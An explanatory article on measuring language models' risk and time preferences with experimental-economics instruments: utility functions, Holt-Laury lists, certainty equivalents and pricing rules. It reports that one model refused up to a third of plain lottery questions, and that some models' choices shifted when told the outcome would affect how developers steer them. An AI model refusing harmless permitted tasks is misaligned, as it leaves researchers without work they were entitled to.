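# Measuring risk and time preferences in language models with the instruments of experimental economics

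## What does it mean to measure a language model's attitude to risk and delay?

Risk preferences describe how someone tends to trade a higher average payoff against certainty, and time preferences describe how they tend to trade a larger payment against an earlier one. Experimental economists estimate both from short, structured tasks in which a volunteer chooses between two gambles, names the price at which she would sell a gamble, or chooses between some money now and more money in a few months. Since about 2023, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

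One reason to measure these attitudes is that people now let language models make decisions for them. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, describe two diners choosing between a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations and a mediocre one that does. Both think the fashionable one is more than twice as good and that they have about a 50% chance of getting a table there. One diner tries the fashionable restaurant and the other books the mediocre one. They differ only in their attitude to risk, so an AI assistant that knows just the odds and how the diners rate the restaurants can't tell which to choose for each of them. If nobody tells the assistant which attitude to apply, it will still choose one way or the other, and its owner may want to know which.

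### Lotteries, utility and delay

In economics, a lottery is a set of possible payoffs, each with a probability. Its expected value is the probability-weighted average of those payoffs, so a 50% chance of $100 (and otherwise nothing) has an expected value of $50. Expected value does not reflect how far apart the payoffs are. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare a coin flip that pays 10 on heads and loses 1 on tails with one that pays 1,000,010 on heads and loses 1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected value of 4.5, but almost nobody would treat them as the same bet.

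A chooser who prefers a sure $50 to a lottery with a 50% chance of paying $100 is risk averse, and one who would accept even a sure $40 is more risk averse than one who would not. A risk-neutral chooser is indifferent between the lottery and $50, while a risk-seeking chooser would need more than $50 to give up the lottery. The sure amount that a chooser values exactly as much as a lottery is the lottery's certainty equivalent for that chooser.

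To compare choosers across different lotteries, economists use a utility function, which assigns a number to each payoff according to how much it is worth to the chooser. They then assume that the chooser ranks lotteries by average utility instead of average dollars. If the second $50 adds less utility than the first, a sure $50 beats an even chance of $100 or nothing. The most common form is the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) function:

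u(x) = x^(1−r) / (1−r)

Here x is the payoff and r is the CRRA coefficient, a single number for risk aversion. At r = 0 utility is just the payoff and the chooser is risk neutral; positive values mean risk aversion and negative values mean risk seeking. (At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, and the natural logarithm of x takes its place.)

If r = 0.5, utility is 2√x. A payoff of $100 then has a utility of 20 and a payoff of nothing has 0, so the 50% chance of $100 has an average utility of 10. A sure payment of $25 also has a utility of 10, because 2√25 = 10. The gamble is therefore worth $25 for sure, half its expected value. With r = 0.2 it would be worth about $42. "Constant relative" means that this proportion stays the same when the size of the payoff changes, so at r = 0.5 a 50% chance of $1,000 is worth $250.

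The coefficient is ambiguous. A person may take the sure payment because she dislikes uncertainty or because she has little use for a second $50. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) notes that economic models often combine these two different motives in one parameter, and that an ordinary lottery question cannot separate them.

Economists similarly describe a person's attitude to delay with a discount factor, the share of its value that a payment keeps when it moves one period into the future. If someone is indifferent between $90 today and $100 in a year, her yearly discount factor is 0.9. A more patient person has a factor closer to 1. If the factor stays constant, $100 in two years is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × $100, or $81, today. Many people's choices do not fit a constant factor, so researchers often use a hyperbolic formula instead, in which value drops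 steeply at first and more slowly afterwards.

### How a model gives an answer

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a rule called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(s_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

where s_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that the researcher can often choose. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token. This drawing is what "sampling" means.

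Suppose a question about two lotteries ends with an instruction to reply with A or B only, and the model's score for A is 1 higher than its score for B. Ignoring all other tokens, the model answers A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% of the time at 0.5, and practically always as the temperature approaches zero. The same model can therefore look hesitant or resolute depending on a setting that has nothing to do with lotteries. Researchers can avoid this problem by reading the difference between the two scores, called the logit gap, directly if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers adjusted in training). Buchanan and Foster (2026) do this for seven models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. For five commercial models whose scores they could not fully inspect, they estimated preferences from repeated answers at a temperature of 1.

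Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At that stage, the model may well continue a question about lotteries with another question. Developers then train it further on human-written examples and human ratings of answers to produce an instruction-tuned model, which replies to what the user asks. Lottery experiments generally use instruction-tuned models, so any risk attitude they measure could come from the original text, the later training, or both.

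Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the experiment measures. Buchanan and Foster wanted to measure the preference that a model brings to a choice before deliberating, so they chose models that do not reason first and made them answer with a single token. A model that reasons first can calculate both expected values before it chooses. Researchers cannot always control whether a model reasons. Mikaelson and colleagues had to drop their comparison of answers with and without reasoning for the newest models because several of them do not let users turn reasoning off. Reasoning models also do not always give a usable answer. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) reports that they sometimes split a question into scenarios with a recommendation for each, and often get stuck without reaching a final answer.

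Each query starts without any memory of the last, because answering a question does not change the model's weights and the model otherwise has only the text that the researcher sends. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) used this to give the same simulated respondents four versions of a budget question, each with a different option presented as the status quo. Human volunteers would probably have noticed the change by the second version. If a researcher puts several questions into one prompt, however, the earlier ones are part of the text and can affect the later answers, so asking ten questions in one prompt is a different experiment from asking them in ten separate prompts.

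### How a model differs from a human subject

Economists usually pay volunteers according to at least one of their choices, so a careless answer can reduce what they earn. A model that picks the riskier lottery wins and loses nothing. Mikaelson and colleagues tried describing payoffs in dollars, game tokens and computer processors, but these payoffs existed only in the prompt. Delays are hypothetical too. A person who chooses $100 in a year has to wait a year for it, but a model that makes the same choice doesn't have to wait.

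Wealth is a less obvious difference between people and models, and it affects the calculated value of a gamble. The example above applied the utility function to the $100 alone. A person who owns $1,000 and applies the same function, with the same r of 0.5, to her total wealth would value the gamble at about $49.40 instead of $25. A researcher can at least ask a human subject about income and savings. A model has neither, so a coefficient estimated from its answers depends on what the researcher assumes about wealth beyond the stated payoffs.

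Language models' answers are cheap to collect. Horton and colleagues report that their experiments ran in minutes for a trivial amount of money, and one of these experiments produced 15,200 answers. But a thousand answers from one model at one temperature are more like one person answering a thousand times than a thousand people answering once. They give a very precise estimate of how that model answers that wording, and little evidence of how another model would answer, or how the same model would answer a different wording.

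### Disposition, imitation or artefact

If a model's choices fit r = 0.5, researchers disagree about what that number describes, and the disagreement matters when someone rewords the question. A good test is a pair of questions from Kahneman and Tversky's work on human choice, which Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025) put to language models in *Behavioral Economics of AI*. In one, you have received $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for sure and a 50% chance of a further $1,000. In the other, you have received $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble with either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure option when the question is about gains and the gamble when it is about losses.

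On one reading, the number describes a default disposition that the model brings to any choice of this kind when the instructions leave the trade-off open. Buchanan and Foster hold a version of this view, restricted to portfolio choices. If they are right, rewording a question without changing its substance should not change the answer, and the two Kahneman and Tversky questions should get the same reply, at least from a model that values final amounts. The most ambitious evidence for a disposition comes from Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, who gave six models a drone-navigation task, a medical triage task and an investment task. In each task, they asked how risky the situation was before asking what to do, so that they would not mistake a model that misjudged the danger for one willing to take risks. Five of the six models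 kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the least cautious of the group in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two.

That exception matters more than Sun and colleagues acknowledge. With all six models included, the models' order in the drone task correlates only weakly with their order in either of the other tasks, and chance could easily produce such a correlation. Sun and colleagues find perfect agreement only after removing the model that disagrees. The stable order among the remaining five models is a real but small result.

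Horton and colleagues treat a model as an implicit simulation of people, because developers train it on a vast record of how people reason about money and on much of the social science about them. They call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, by analogy with the *Homo economicus* of economic theory. If a measured preference is an imitation of some human respondent, the answer should change when the prompt describes a different respondent, and it should follow human quirks, including the switch in risk attitude between gains and losses. Their experiment with gambles fits the first prediction well. When asked for certainty equivalents, three of the more capable models of the time mostly gave the expected value. When the prompt told the same models that they were "very bad at math", their certainty equivalents moved toward a familiar human pattern, too high for small chances of winning and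 too low for large ones.

This reading is hard to apply when the prompt doesn't describe a person. In games about dividing money, Horton and colleagues found that models without an assigned persona chose quite differently from the human subjects, and differently from one another. So when a model answers a lottery question without a persona, it may be imitating somebody, but we can't tell whom. This mostly doesn't trouble Horton and colleagues, because they regard the model as a tool for learning about people.

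A more deflationary reading is that the number is an artefact of the question. The model may favour the option labelled A, the option it reads first, or whichever answer a particular phrase makes likely, and a researcher who fits a utility function to such answers will still get a coefficient. On this reading, rewording the question should change the answer in ways that no theory of choice would predict, and swapping the labels might reverse it. None of the works discussed here claims that all measured preferences are artefacts, but Buchanan and Foster test for the possibility. When they offered models two identical portfolios labelled A and B, several put nearly all their probability on one label. The same models almost always preferred a portfolio with both a higher return and a lower risk, which is hard to explain if the content of the options has no effect. A model's answers can therefore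 reflect both an artefact and a preference, and researchers have to separate the two.

Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether rewording a question changes how models value a gamble. They offered models a sure amount or a 50% chance of 20 tokens, rewrote the question in 37 ways that kept its content ("5 in 10 times" for "50%", for example), and added 31 sentences that should make no difference to a genuine preference, such as a remark that a financial adviser will review the answer. Excluding the most variable fifth of the versions, three of the four frontier models valued the gamble almost identically throughout, while Claude Opus 5's valuation moved by up to about 0.9 of a token. Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the steadiness of newer models to their greater tendency to calculate the expected value and choose accordingly. The steadiness is therefore consistent with the disposition reading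 but doesn't establish it, since a model that calculates would also answer consistently when the question is reworded. Whether a habit of calculating counts as a "preference" is partly a matter of definition, and it may not matter much for predicting the next answer, provided the model goes on calculating when the choice no longer looks like an exercise.

### Measuring before and after training

The most concrete reason to run these tests is to find out how training has changed a model's choices. Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished model on a chosen set of examples. A company might fine-tune a model on insurance decisions, or on investment choices that suit a cautious client. It would then want to know whether the model's choices about other gambles had also changed, and perhaps its choices about waiting. The training data may not mention either kind of choice, so the company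 has to measure them.

It is fairly well established that training can change a language model's risky choices. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, toward two chosen levels of risk aversion, and its answers to portfolio questions not included in the training implied levels close to both targets. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* also reports success with fine-tuning where instructions in the prompt had failed, and finds that one of its two training methods still worked on questions unlike the training examples. Betley and colleagues (reviewed in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) fine-tuned models to make risk-seeking decisions and found that the models then also described themselves as risk-seeking when asked.

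We can compare a model's preferences before and after training without settling what a preference in a language model is, as long as the difference comes from how the model handles risk or delay. If the riskier option were labelled B in most of the training examples, the model might learn to answer B, which would look like a greater appetite for risk on a lottery test with the same layout. Buchanan and Foster trained and tested more carefully than that, but their results still show why it is necessary to check for label effects. On an index where 1 means the model treats two identical portfolios with different labels equally, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.84 before fine-tuning and about 0.99 after. The training changed how much labels affected the model's choices as well as its attitude to risk.

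## How does a list of paired lotteries reveal a risk attitude?

A researcher can test a model before and after fine-tuning with a multiple price list, a table of paired options in which one side improves row by row. The row where someone switches sides reveals their preference. *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) presents a ten-row version that researchers have since used on people and language models.

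Each row offers a choice between two lotteries. Option A, the safer one, pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. These amounts are the same in every row. Both options have the same chance of paying their higher prize, and this chance rises from 10% in row 1 to 100% in row 10.

| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $1.64 | $0.475 |
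| 2 | 20% | $1.68 | $0.85 |
| 3 | 30% | $1.72 | $1.225 |
| 4 | 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 |
| 5 | 50% | $1.80 | $1.975 |
| 6 | 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 |
| 7 | 70% | $1.88 | $2.725 |
| 8 | 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 |
| 9 | 90% | $1.96 | $3.475 |
| 10 | 100% | $2.00 | $3.85 |

In row 4, Option A is worth 0.4 × $2.00 + 0.6 × $1.60 = $1.76 on average, and Option B is worth 0.4 × $3.85 + 0.6 × $0.10 = $1.60. In row 5, A is worth $1.80 and B is worth $1.975. A risk-neutral chooser therefore takes A in the first four rows and B in the other six. Taking A more than four times indicates risk aversion, and taking it fewer times indicates risk seeking. Row 10 involves no risk, so anyone who takes A there is choosing $2.00 over $3.85 and has probably misread the question.

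### From a switch row to a coefficient

To connect the switch row with the CRRA coefficient r, we put the payoffs into the utility function, which is 2√x at r = 0.5. In row 6, Option A has an average utility of 2.71 and Option B has 2.61, so a person with r = 0.5 still chooses A. In row 7, the averages are 2.74 and 2.94, so she switches to B after making six safe choices.

Other values of r also lead to six safe choices. To find the limits, we calculate the r that would make a chooser indifferent between A and B in a given row. It is about 0.15 in row 5 and about 0.41 in row 6. Anyone with an r between those values takes A in row 5 and B in row 6, which makes five safe choices. Repeating the calculation for the other rows gives Holt and Laury's table, shown here with the share of their subjects in each group. "20×" means they multiplied every payoff by 20.

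| Safe choices | Range of r | Small real payoffs | 20×, hypothetical | 20×, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | below −0.95 | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.95 to −0.49 | 1% | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | −0.49 to −0.15 | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
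| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

About two thirds of the subjects were risk averse even when the largest prize was $3.85.

The ranges are wide. Five safe choices are compatible with both r = 0.15, at which a 50% chance of $100 is worth about $44 for sure, and r = 0.41, at which it is worth about $31. Researchers who need a single number often take the middle of the range. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2025) did this for 88 students who filled in the Holt-Laury list and two other lists, and reports average coefficients of 0.523 for men and 0.694 for women.

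Midpoints are tolerable for a group of people, whose true coefficients are presumably spread across each range. They are much less useful for a single model. If a model has an r of 0.2 and makes the same five safe choices every time, its estimated r will be 0.28 however often the test is repeated. Fine-tuning could also raise a model's r from 0.16 to 0.40 without changing any of its answers, while a rise from 0.40 to 0.42 would add a safe choice.

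### When someone switches more than once

The table also applies only to a chooser who switches once. Suppose someone takes A in rows 1 to 4, B in row 5, A in row 6, and B from then on. No value of r produces this pattern, because a higher chance of the better prize always improves Option B more than Option A.

Of Holt and Laury's 212 subjects, 28 (13%) switched back from B to A at least once when they first filled in the list with small payoffs, and 14 (7%) did so the last time. The rate was between 8% and 10% when the payoffs were hypothetical. Most of these people switched back only once, and their answers usually still fell into a block of As and a block of Bs, with a few strays. Holt and Laury therefore counted the safe choices and ignored the order of the answers. Leaving out everyone who had switched back typically changed the average number of safe choices by less than 0.2.

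Counting safe choices is reasonable for people who make an occasional slip, but it can badly misdescribe a language model. A model that answers at random makes five safe choices on average, which the table lists as slight risk aversion. If the safer lottery is always labeled A, a model that always answers A makes ten safe choices and looks extremely cautious. Reports should therefore include the number of times the model switched between the safer and riskier lotteries, along with the count of safe choices.

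Holt and Laury also fitted a choice rule that allows for error:

P(A) = U_A^(1/μ) / (U_A^(1/μ) + U_B^(1/μ))

U_A and U_B are the average utilities of the two options, and μ measures noise. As μ approaches zero, the chooser always takes the better option. As it grows, she comes closer to choosing at random. A risk-neutral chooser with μ = 0.1 takes A 72% of the time in row 4, where A is slightly better, and 28% of the time in row 5, where A is slightly worse. About 8% of the time, she will take B in row 4 and A in row 5, although her attitude to risk has not changed. A few reversals near the switch row therefore do not prove that a chooser lacks a stable preference. Reversals in row 1 or row 9 are harder to attribute to noise.

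### Real and hypothetical payoffs

After subjects filled in the list, Holt and Laury picked one row at random and paid out the lottery each person had chosen in that row. They also ran versions with every payoff multiplied by 20, 50 or 90. In the 90-times version, Option A paid $180 or $144 and Option B paid $346.50 or $9.

When the money was real, larger payoffs made people much more cautious. The average number of safe choices was 5.2 or 5.3 with the small payoffs, 6.0 with payoffs 20 times as large, 6.8 at 50 times and 7.2 at 90 times. With the largest payoffs, a third of the people took Option B only in row 10, where it carried no risk. When the larger payoffs were hypothetical, the averages were 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3, about the same as with the small payoffs.

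Harrison, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in a comment also titled *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, objected that subjects had always faced the large real payoffs after the small ones, so task order might explain part of the increase. In a reply with the same title, Holt and Laury ran the experiment on new subjects who each saw only one version. Multiplying real payoffs by 20 raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying hypothetical payoffs by 20 raised it from 5.6 to 5.7. Task order may affect the size of the increase, but it doesn't explain the difference between real and hypothetical money.

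The result is awkward for the CRRA function, under which multiplying every payoff by 20 should leave each choice unchanged. Holt and Laury fitted a more flexible function to the real-payoff data instead:

U(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r))) / a

Its relative risk aversion is r + a(1 − r)x^(1−r), which grows with the payoff x. With their estimates of r = 0.269 and a = 0.029, relative risk aversion is about 0.30 for a payoff of $2, 0.58 for $40 and 1.21 for $180. A person's coefficient therefore means little unless we know which payoffs she was choosing between.

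A language model never earns anything, so its answers should be compared with those of people choosing between hypothetical payoffs. In the 20× version, people made an average of 4.9 safe choices when the payoffs were hypothetical and 6.0 when they were real. The distinction hardly matters for small payoffs, where the two averages in the later experiment were 5.6 and 5.7, but it matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do with a large sum. Clatterbuck and colleagues hold that even people's hypothetical choices do not predict their actual ones.

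Mikaelson and colleagues found that multiplying the payoffs made several models considerably more risk averse, whereas people's answers change little when hypothetical payoffs are multiplied. They used a different kind of list, in which the gamble is the same in every row and the sure amount rises. The gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which they raised from $10 to $10 million across lists. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble at about 5% below its expected value at $10 and about 15% below at $10 million. The shortfall grew from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value throughout.

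These changes are large on the Holt-Laury scale. For this gamble, a discount of 5% corresponds to an r of just under 0.4, or five safe choices, and a discount of 15% to about 1.1, or eight safe choices. Although the money was imaginary, the frontier models behaved more like people playing for real money. The comparison isn't exact, because Holt and Laury's stakes, both real and hypothetical, were far below $10 million. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest two explanations that both fit their data. The models may be reproducing descriptions of human caution in their training text, or developers' later training may have made them more cautious when more is at stake.

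Telling a model what its winnings will affect can also change its choices. Mikaelson and colleagues told models that the tokens they won would decide how much money a person received, how many extra processors an AI system got, or how strongly developers would steer it toward helpful behaviour. Compared with the same gamble without a stated consequence, choices changed reliably in 20 of 42 comparisons, 18 of them toward the sure amount. None of these descriptions affected GPT-5.6 Sol's choices.

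### How researchers give the list to a model

A human subject gets a sheet of paper with ten rows, but a researcher testing a model has to decide how much of that sheet to put in each prompt.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, put a whole list into one prompt. They gave a persona to each of two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and described a gamble that paid $200 with a probability of 30% and $100 otherwise. The models had to accept or reject seven sure amounts, from $200 down to $100. Liu and colleagues took the point where "accept" turned into "reject" as the certainty equivalent. They switched off random sampling so that each prompt had only one answer.

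The persona made almost no difference to these answers. For Llama, the fitted exponent that describes how value grows with gains was 1.218 for male personas and 1.219 for female ones. When Liu and colleagues asked the same model directly about each persona's attitude to risk, it classified 94.5% of the women and 24.5% of the men as risk averse. They suggest that the models cannot maintain a persona during a complicated task. The format may also be partly responsible. The prompt stated the gamble's expected value, $130, and listed the sure amounts in descending order, so a model could complete the list sensibly without using the persona.

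A model could also answer a whole list consistently without having a stable risk attitude. Completed lists usually switch from A to B only once, so after four A's, another A or a lasting change to B is probably a more likely continuation of the text than an irregular mixture. The model might then switch in a different row the next time it is given the list. It may also have read about the Holt-Laury list itself, whose payoffs are easy to recognise, including that a risk-neutral person makes four safe choices.

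Holt and Laury noticed that their subjects often began with the easy rows at the top and bottom, and crossed out and changed answers near the row where they switched lotteries. A model that answers in order without reasoning first can't go back and change row 4 after answering row 6.

Sending each row as a separate query prevents any answer from influencing another. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a template that describes a standard lottery-choice experiment with two options, and the model answers with one capital letter. The template prints payoffs in whole dollars, which is harmless for most lotteries but would make the Holt-Laury list unusable, because Option A would appear to pay $2 or $2 and Option B $4 or $0. Reusing it for this list requires printing the cents or multiplying the payoffs by 20, which gives $40 or $32 for Option A and $77 or $2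 for Option B.

Mikaelson and colleagues compared the two formats by setting their 50% chance of 20 tokens against eleven sure amounts from 5 to 15 tokens, either all in one prompt or each in its own. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, the certainty equivalent was the same in both formats. For Claude Opus 5, it differed by about 1.5 tokens, on a gamble with an expected value of 10. Older OpenAI models were closer to risk neutral when all the amounts were in one prompt.

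Mikaelson and colleagues think that the full list makes it easier to calculate the lottery's expected value and compare it with the sure amounts. They found the same shift toward risk neutrality when older models wrote out their reasoning, which supports this explanation. But the lottery's expected value, 10 tokens, was also exactly in the middle of their list, so a model that always switches halfway down would look risk neutral. On the Holt-Laury list, the same habit would make it look slightly risk averse.

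As a compromise, some researchers ask one row at a time but keep the earlier rows and answers in the prompt. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* because human respondents remember their previous answers. This makes the procedure closer to how people answer, but it brings back the risk of pattern completion.

A researcher who samples answers must turn them into a switch row. Song and colleagues asked every question three times and kept the majority answer. This removes only some of the noise. If a model takes Option A 60% of the time in some row, the majority of three answers will be A 65% of the time. Keeping only the majority answer also hides the difference between a model that always chooses A and one that chooses it two times out of three.

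Mikaelson and colleagues asked each row 50 times and fitted a curve to the share of answers that chose the sure amount. Most frontier models switched abruptly, always taking the gamble up to some sure amount and never above it. For these models, 50 answers give hardly more information than one, and the certainty equivalent is again a range. Mikaelson and colleagues estimated 9.49 tokens for GPT-5.6, which they count as perfect risk neutrality. The model presumably chose the gamble over a sure 9 tokens but took the sure amount at 10, where the two options are equal in expected value. The fitted curve then put the switch between 9 and 10. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro switched more gradually in several conditions, as people usually do.

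Separate queries also provide a better test of whether a model has one switching point, because the prompt contains no pattern for the model to continue. Mikaelson and colleagues discarded a set of answers if it failed certain checks, including whether the share of sure choices rose with the sure amount. Among models from seven families, they discarded 16 sets from the older generation and 6 from the newer one. Newer models seem to choose more consistently even when each row is a separate query.

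Refusals are a newer problem. Claude Opus 5.5 refused up to a third of the queries in some conditions with only a gamble and a sure amount. A list with missing rows doesn't give a reliable count of safe choices, and Mikaelson and colleagues left the model out of their main analysis.

### What models have answered

Song and colleagues ran the most direct comparison between people and models on lists of this type. They had survey answers from 64 people in Sydney, 997 in Hong Kong, 101 in Dhaka and 145 in Nanjing. The Nanjing survey used Holt and Laury's exact payoffs. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-mini, each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked for the choices the person would make. They instructed the models to compare the options' expected values but to reply only with their choice. Song and colleagues then estimated r from the people's choices and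 from the models' choices.

| City | People | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

Song and colleagues conclude that both models are generally more risk averse than people. GPT-4o was more risk averse than the respondents in each of the four cities, but o1-mini was less risk averse than those in Hong Kong, who made up more than three quarters of all respondents.

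On the Holt-Laury scale, the people in Nanjing correspond to four safe choices and both models to five, so a statistically significant difference amounts to about one row. The much larger gaps in Sydney and Hong Kong come from a different list, with nine choices between a sure amount and a gamble. In the Sydney version, the gamble paid 20 or 0.5, and only the most cautious people would take 1 for certain over a 30% chance of 20. A CRRA chooser does so only if r is above about 1.36, and such a chooser also takes the sure amount in the other eight questions. The Hong Kong list multiplied all payoffs by 100, which doesn't change this threshold. GPT-4o's averages of 1.387 and 1.620 are both above that threshold. They show that the model almost always chose the sure amount, but no question on the list could distinguish an r of 1.4 from an r of 3.

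Song and colleagues also translated the prompt into Chinese for the Hong Kong and Nanjing respondents, most of whom had answered in Chinese. This moved all four estimates further from the human ones. Three moved by 0.12 or less, but GPT-4o's coefficient on the Nanjing list rose from 0.357 to 0.951, equivalent to going from five safe choices to seven. Song and colleagues attribute the worse fit to the models' mostly English training text, although they didn't test this explanation. Translating the prompt changed GPT-4o's answers to the Holt-Laury list more than replacing the model with o1-mini did.

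These numbers describe how two 2024 models simulated particular people, not the models' default attitudes, and are now mainly of historical interest. Mikaelson and colleagues' results for a series of OpenAI models give some idea of how risk attitudes have changed since. For the 50% chance of 20 tokens, the average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which means r fell from about 0.29 to 0.10 and then 0.07. If the same coefficients applied to the Holt-Laury list, GPT-4.1 would make five safe choices and both later models would make four.

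## How is a model asked to put a price on a gamble?

Mikaelson and colleagues inferred what a gamble was worth to a model from hundreds of separate choices. Asking the model for the amount directly is quicker, and a stated price can be more precise than a switch row because it can take any value. But asking for a price also gives the model more ways to answer without expressing a preference. It can pick a round number, copy an example from the prompt, or calculate and report the expected value.

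### Asking, offering and narrowing in

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) wanted to make a model more or less cautious by editing its internal activations, and first needed to measure its existing preferences. They told Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, that it was starting with $100 and asked for the most it would pay to take part in a gamble. Each gamble had stated chances of winning $100, $50 or nothing, and the model had to answer with a single number and no explanation. They also had the model make 3,000 choices between pairs of such gambles, which showed its preferences in more detail than the prices did. One possible reason is that the model may have given its prices in round numbers.

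In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for the smallest amount it would accept instead of taking a gamble. They told the model to think step by step and give a reason before the amount. They repeated this 15 times for each gamble.

A researcher can instead offer a ladder of sure amounts and have the model accept or reject each one. Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, tested nine models on ladders with seven amounts. They kept a model only if more than 80% of its answers had a single switching point, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo passed. Liu and colleagues reused this ladder but told their models to start with "accept" and switch exactly once, to "reject". This makes the answers consistent, but researchers can't tell whether the models would have switched only once without the instruction.

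The gaps in a ladder can also make a model appear to have a risk attitude it doesn't have. Liu and colleagues' gamble between $200 and $100 has an expected value of $130, so a risk-neutral model accepts a sure $141.42 and rejects the next amount on the ladder, $125.99. The midpoint between those amounts is about $133.70, which corresponds to an r of about −0.5. A risk-neutral model would therefore look clearly risk seeking on this gamble. Errors like this partly cancel out over many gambles, but not in a before-and-after comparison on a single ladder.

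Basing each offer on the previous answers narrows the range in which the chooser's certainty equivalent can lie. Suppose a 50% chance of $100 is worth $40 to her. Offered a sure $50, she takes it. Offered $25, she prefers the gamble. The next offers, each halfway between the highest amount she has refused and the lowest she has accepted, are $37.50, $43.75 and about $40.63. After five answers, we know that her certainty equivalent is between $37.50 and $40.63. However, this method never returns to an earlier question, so it can't correct a mistake. If she accepts the $25 by mistake, all later offers will be below $25, and she will appear to have an r of about 0.5 instead of 0.24. A model that answers with some randomness will make such mistakes, so the whole sequence has to be repeated.

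Ross and colleagues combined the two methods by following the first ladder with a second one that covered only the gap where the model had switched. Hartley and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and abandoned it. The model often misread the size of losses, and the gaps between large amounts were too wide. When the prompt also gave the model a personality, it often accepted or rejected every amount. Direct questions produced fewer wild answers, but they allow a model to price a 50% chance of $100 at $120, which a ladder would prevent.

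### Buying, selling and the incentive to be honest

Zhu and colleagues asked for a buying price, while Hartley and colleagues asked for a selling price. People often want more for something they own than they would pay to get it, so the two prices can differ even for the same gamble. People who expect to haggle also have a reason to misstate both, naming a low price as a buyer and a high one as a seller.

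Economists try to remove this motive with a rule named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. In the version that *Eliciting Informed Preferences* (2025) sets out, a buyer states what the item is worth to her, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If her stated amount is at least the drawn price, she buys the item at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money.

Suppose the gamble is worth $40 to the buyer. If she states $50 and the price drawn is $45, she has to pay $45 for something worth $40 to her. If she states $30 and the price drawn is $35, she misses the chance to buy it for $35. Stating $40 avoids both mistakes, because her answer determines whether she buys but not what she pays. To find a selling price, the experimenter draws a random offer, and the owner sells if the offer is at least her asking price.

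*The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites one paper arguing that the rule does not necessarily reward honesty and another on its failure with inexperienced subjects. The rule also requires someone to carry out the transactions. In an experiment described in *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people bid up to $15 for the use of an AI-written text. They knew the rule, but no payment depended on their bids, so the paper treats the bids as hypothetical or only weakly incentivised.

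A researcher can include the pricing rule in a language model's prompt, but the model never pays $45 or gains or loses money from the gamble. Including the rule may still change the price the model gives, perhaps because the rule resembles the instructions for an economics experiment. That would be an effect of wording, and it wouldn't make the new price a more honest report of what the gamble is worth to the model.

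### From a price to a coefficient

If a chooser prices a 50% chance of $100 at c dollars, the CRRA function gives

r = 1 − ln(0.5) / ln(c/100)

A price of $40 gives an r of about 0.24, $45 gives about 0.13, and $50 gives 0. People and models often answer in round numbers, so the table also shows which values of r would produce each answer if the chooser rounded her price to the nearest $5.

| Stated price | r | Values of r that round to this price |
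|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.42 | 0.38 to 0.46 |
| $35 | 0.34 | 0.29 to 0.38 |
| $40 | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.29 |
| $45 | 0.13 | 0.07 to 0.19 |
| $50 | 0 | −0.08 to 0.07 |
| $55 | −0.16 | −0.25 to −0.08 |

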